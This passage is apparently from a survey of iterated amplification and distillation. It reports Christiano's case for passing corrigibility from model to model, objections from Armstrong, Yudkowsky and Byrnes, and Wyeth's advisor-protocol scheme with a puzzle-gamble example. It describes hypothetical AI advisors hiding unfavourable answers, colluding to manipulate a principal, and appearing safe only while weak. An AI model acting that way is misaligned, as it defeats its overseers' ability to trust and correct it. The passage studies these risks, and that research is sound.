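His argument requires that the team be able to search for faults, and he described meeting this condition as a main part of designing the amplification step. He also accepted that a student could perform arbitrarily badly after deployment until it received corrective training, but that training would come too late if the failure were catastrophic.

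In the replies to *Prize for probable problems*, another commenter argued that safety depends largely on decisions in extreme situations, which engineers can't easily test, so even the first distillation might lose safety without anyone noticing. Christiano answered that he mainly needs the student to remain corrigible, meaning roughly that it leaves people in control and able to correct it. A student could misjudge many unfamiliar situations and still be corrigible. He thought corrigibility was probably easy enough to learn, but he was far from certain, and he was less confident that training could prevent catastrophic failures in unfamiliar situations.

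### Whether safety survives growth in ability

Stuart Armstrong objected that a model may be "nice" only because it lacks power or hasn't thought of certain strategies. Checking its behaviour would then tell us little about a more capable successor. For example, suppose an AI is indifferent to how much energy it uses, and its consumption starts at one watt and rises tenfold each round. Its indifference looks harmless for the first few rounds, but after ten it uses 10 gigawatts.

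Christiano replied that an aligned model, as he defines it, must both behave well now and judge its successor in a way that preserves alignment, including the successor's own ability to judge the next model. Armstrong agreed that the induction holds under this definition, but found it much less intuitive that a person could establish such a property in the first model. He suspected that any definition strong enough to produce a good outcome would already contain nearly everything people want from the AI, so the induction would add little.

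One reply to Armstrong described a model that tries to help people, treats its understanding of what they want as incomplete, and asks them when it is unsure. Such a model could stay safe through many rounds while it learned more. This kind of corrigibility is more plausible to pass on than a complete set of human values, because the first model doesn't need the right answer to every later question. But a more capable model has more ways to influence the people it asks, so corrigibility needs to be tested again at each level of ability.

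Eliezer Yudkowsky questioned whether a team inherits safety from its members. A large group of simple agents can carry out a computation that none of them understands, so their good intentions don't control what the computation does. Christiano answered that he doesn't rely on good parts making a good whole. He thinks particular optimization pressures cause misalignment, and he wants to build weak agents without harmful pressures, then combine them without adding any. He later described this as a goal that he hadn't shown to be possible, so the second step of the induction remains unproven.

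### Wyeth's advisors

In 2025, Cole Wyeth proposed a related scheme, developed with Abram Demski, called adversarially robust augmentation and distillation. Christiano's scheme gets its extra ability from copies working together, while Wyeth's gets it from a separately trained advisor that nobody has to trust:

1. Choose a principal, such as a person, whose values are acceptable.
2. Train an advisor that is slightly more capable than the principal.
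3. Let the principal consult the advisor only through a protocol, which is a set of rules designed so that accepted advice can't make the principal worse off on average.
4. Train the advisor to give advice that the principal can use under those rules.
5. Record how the principal acts with the advisor's help, and train a student to imitate the pair.
6. Make the student the new principal and repeat the process.

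Wyeth illustrates the protocol with a gamble. The principal can take $6 or gamble on one of ten mathematical puzzles, picked at random. The gamble pays $10 if the puzzle's solution has a certain feature, which half of all solutions have. If the advisor solves seven of the puzzles and all seven would pay, the gamble is worth at least $7, so the principal should take it. If the advisor solves only five, it may be hiding five solutions that wouldn't pay, so the principal should value the gamble at $5 and take the $6.

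But suppose the principal knows that the other five puzzles are too hard even for the advisor. The advisor can't have hidden their solutions, so each puzzle still has an even chance of paying, and the gamble is worth $7.50. A limit on the advisor's computing ability can therefore make its advice safe to use. By default, Wyeth would restrict the advisor to proving or disproving statements that the principal chose, and a program would check the proofs, so the advisor could choose only whether to produce a proof.

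The distillation step assumes that imitation is safe and faithful. Wyeth relies on Cohen and Hutter's argument for its safety. To be faithful, the student has to act as the principal would in new situations and over long periods, so Byrnes's doubts about copying a learning process matter here. Wyeth expects engineers to solve this generalization problem before AI systems become dangerous, but accepts that learned objectives could be a serious obstacle. One commenter asked how a person could produce enough data for the first distillation, and how engineers would know that the data covered the decisions that matter for safety. In reply, Wyeth treated this as part of the same problem. Most of the scheme could also run without imitation, but it would be considerably less capable.

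Byrnes also objected that the advisors might all share a misaligned goal and collude to manipulate the principal. Wyeth thought this very unlikely because the advisors would come from separate training runs, and would prevent them from messaging each other anyway. The restriction on messages is the better safeguard, since models from separate training runs often share mistakes.

Other commenters doubted that anyone could prove advice harmless when human values are so complicated. Wyeth answered that the theorem wouldn't need to define those values, only to show that the principal does no worse by its own standards. This answer is reasonable for the gamble, where the payoffs are known, but nobody has designed a protocol for advice about messier decisions. Wyeth said most of the mathematics remained to be done and estimated a 25% chance of catastrophic failure even if everyone carried out the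 plan correctly.

Wyeth now doubts that the scheme is workable, although it may still help theoretical research. A language model can store the results of an enormous amount of computation during training, so it is hard to know what an advisor can't work out. In the gamble, the advisor might have solved the five hardest puzzles during training and be hiding solutions that don't pay. The gamble would then be worth only $5, and a principal who valued it at $7.50 would be wrong to turn down the $6.
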